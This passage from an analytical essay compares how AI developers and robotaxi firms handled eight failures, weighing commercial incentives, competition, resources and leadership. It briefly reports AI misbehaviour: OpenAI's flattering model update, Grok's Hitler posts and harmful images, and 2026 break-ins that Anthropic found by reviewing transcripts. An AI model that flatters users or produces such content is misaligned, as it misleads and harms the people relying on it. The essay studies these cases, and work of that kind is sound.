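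Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be open. Nolan (2026) pointed out that it and OpenAI were preparing stock market listings expected to value each at more than $1 trillion. A company benefits from disclosing bad news before it sells shares. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubts that Anthropic holds these beliefs very deeply. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026, Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. Anthropic's conduct since July is some evidence against that view, though the company would also have had reason to appear committed to safety in the months before a listing.

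Spare resources explain almost nothing about how these companies first responded, because all of them could afford to stop. Resources do help explain how the two car programmes ended, since each survived only as long as a larger company was willing to fund it. Even in those cases, the larger company's willingness to pay mattered more than its ability to pay. General Motors, for instance, announced a $6 billion share buyback six months before it gave up on Cruise's robotaxis.

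Competition has had mixed effects. xAI launched Grok 4 a day after the Hitler posts, which is consistent with competitive pressure, but Anthropic paused despite also being in a close race. A long pause can leave a company far behind its rivals, as happened to Cruise. In August 2023, California allowed both Cruise and its rival Waymo to sell driverless rides in San Francisco around the clock. By late 2024, Cruise was still testing with safety drivers while Waymo was selling more than 150,000 rides a week, and General Motors cited the increasingly competitive market when it withdrew. But Cruise's pause lasted 14 months, so its losses don't show that a two-week pause would do similar harm.

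Two cases fit none of the four explanations well. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update without a government order, and a rival's lead would have been a reason to keep a model that users rated highly. Its managers may have acted simply because the repair was easy. They had the previous version ready and could restore it in about a day. xAI removed Grok's July instructions just as easily. Companies seem to make easy repairs quickly whatever they believe, so we can learn little about a company from a fast rollback.

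Uber is the other company that doesn't fit the pattern. In 2018 it halted tests in cities where no official had asked it to, although its ample cash, reputation for ignoring rules and competition with Waymo would all have suggested a short pause. A death may be enough to make almost any company do that. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had also been in the job for less than seven months and had been hired to repair the company's conduct, so the accident gave him an opportunity to make changes, much as the strike did for the head of Pacific Hospital.

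### Eight failures and who described them

Eight failures at six companies are too few to separate four explanations that often occur together. The failures also vary in severity, from a death to a form that went to a spam folder. Pressure generally grows with harm, so some of the apparent effect of regulators may come from the severity of the failure. The comparison between the two Grok failures has this weakness, because the images hurt identifiable people, including children, in a way that the July posts mostly did not.

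The incidents differ as much in the quality of their records as in the harm they caused. The NTSB used its legal powers to investigate Uber. Cruise paid for its own inquiry, but regulators and prosecutors checked the result. For the break-ins of 2026, most of the public record comes from the developers, and Rijo noted that Anthropic's October report gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed.

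Anthropic has two rows in the table partly because it went through hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. Meta has one row and has not said how far back it looked.
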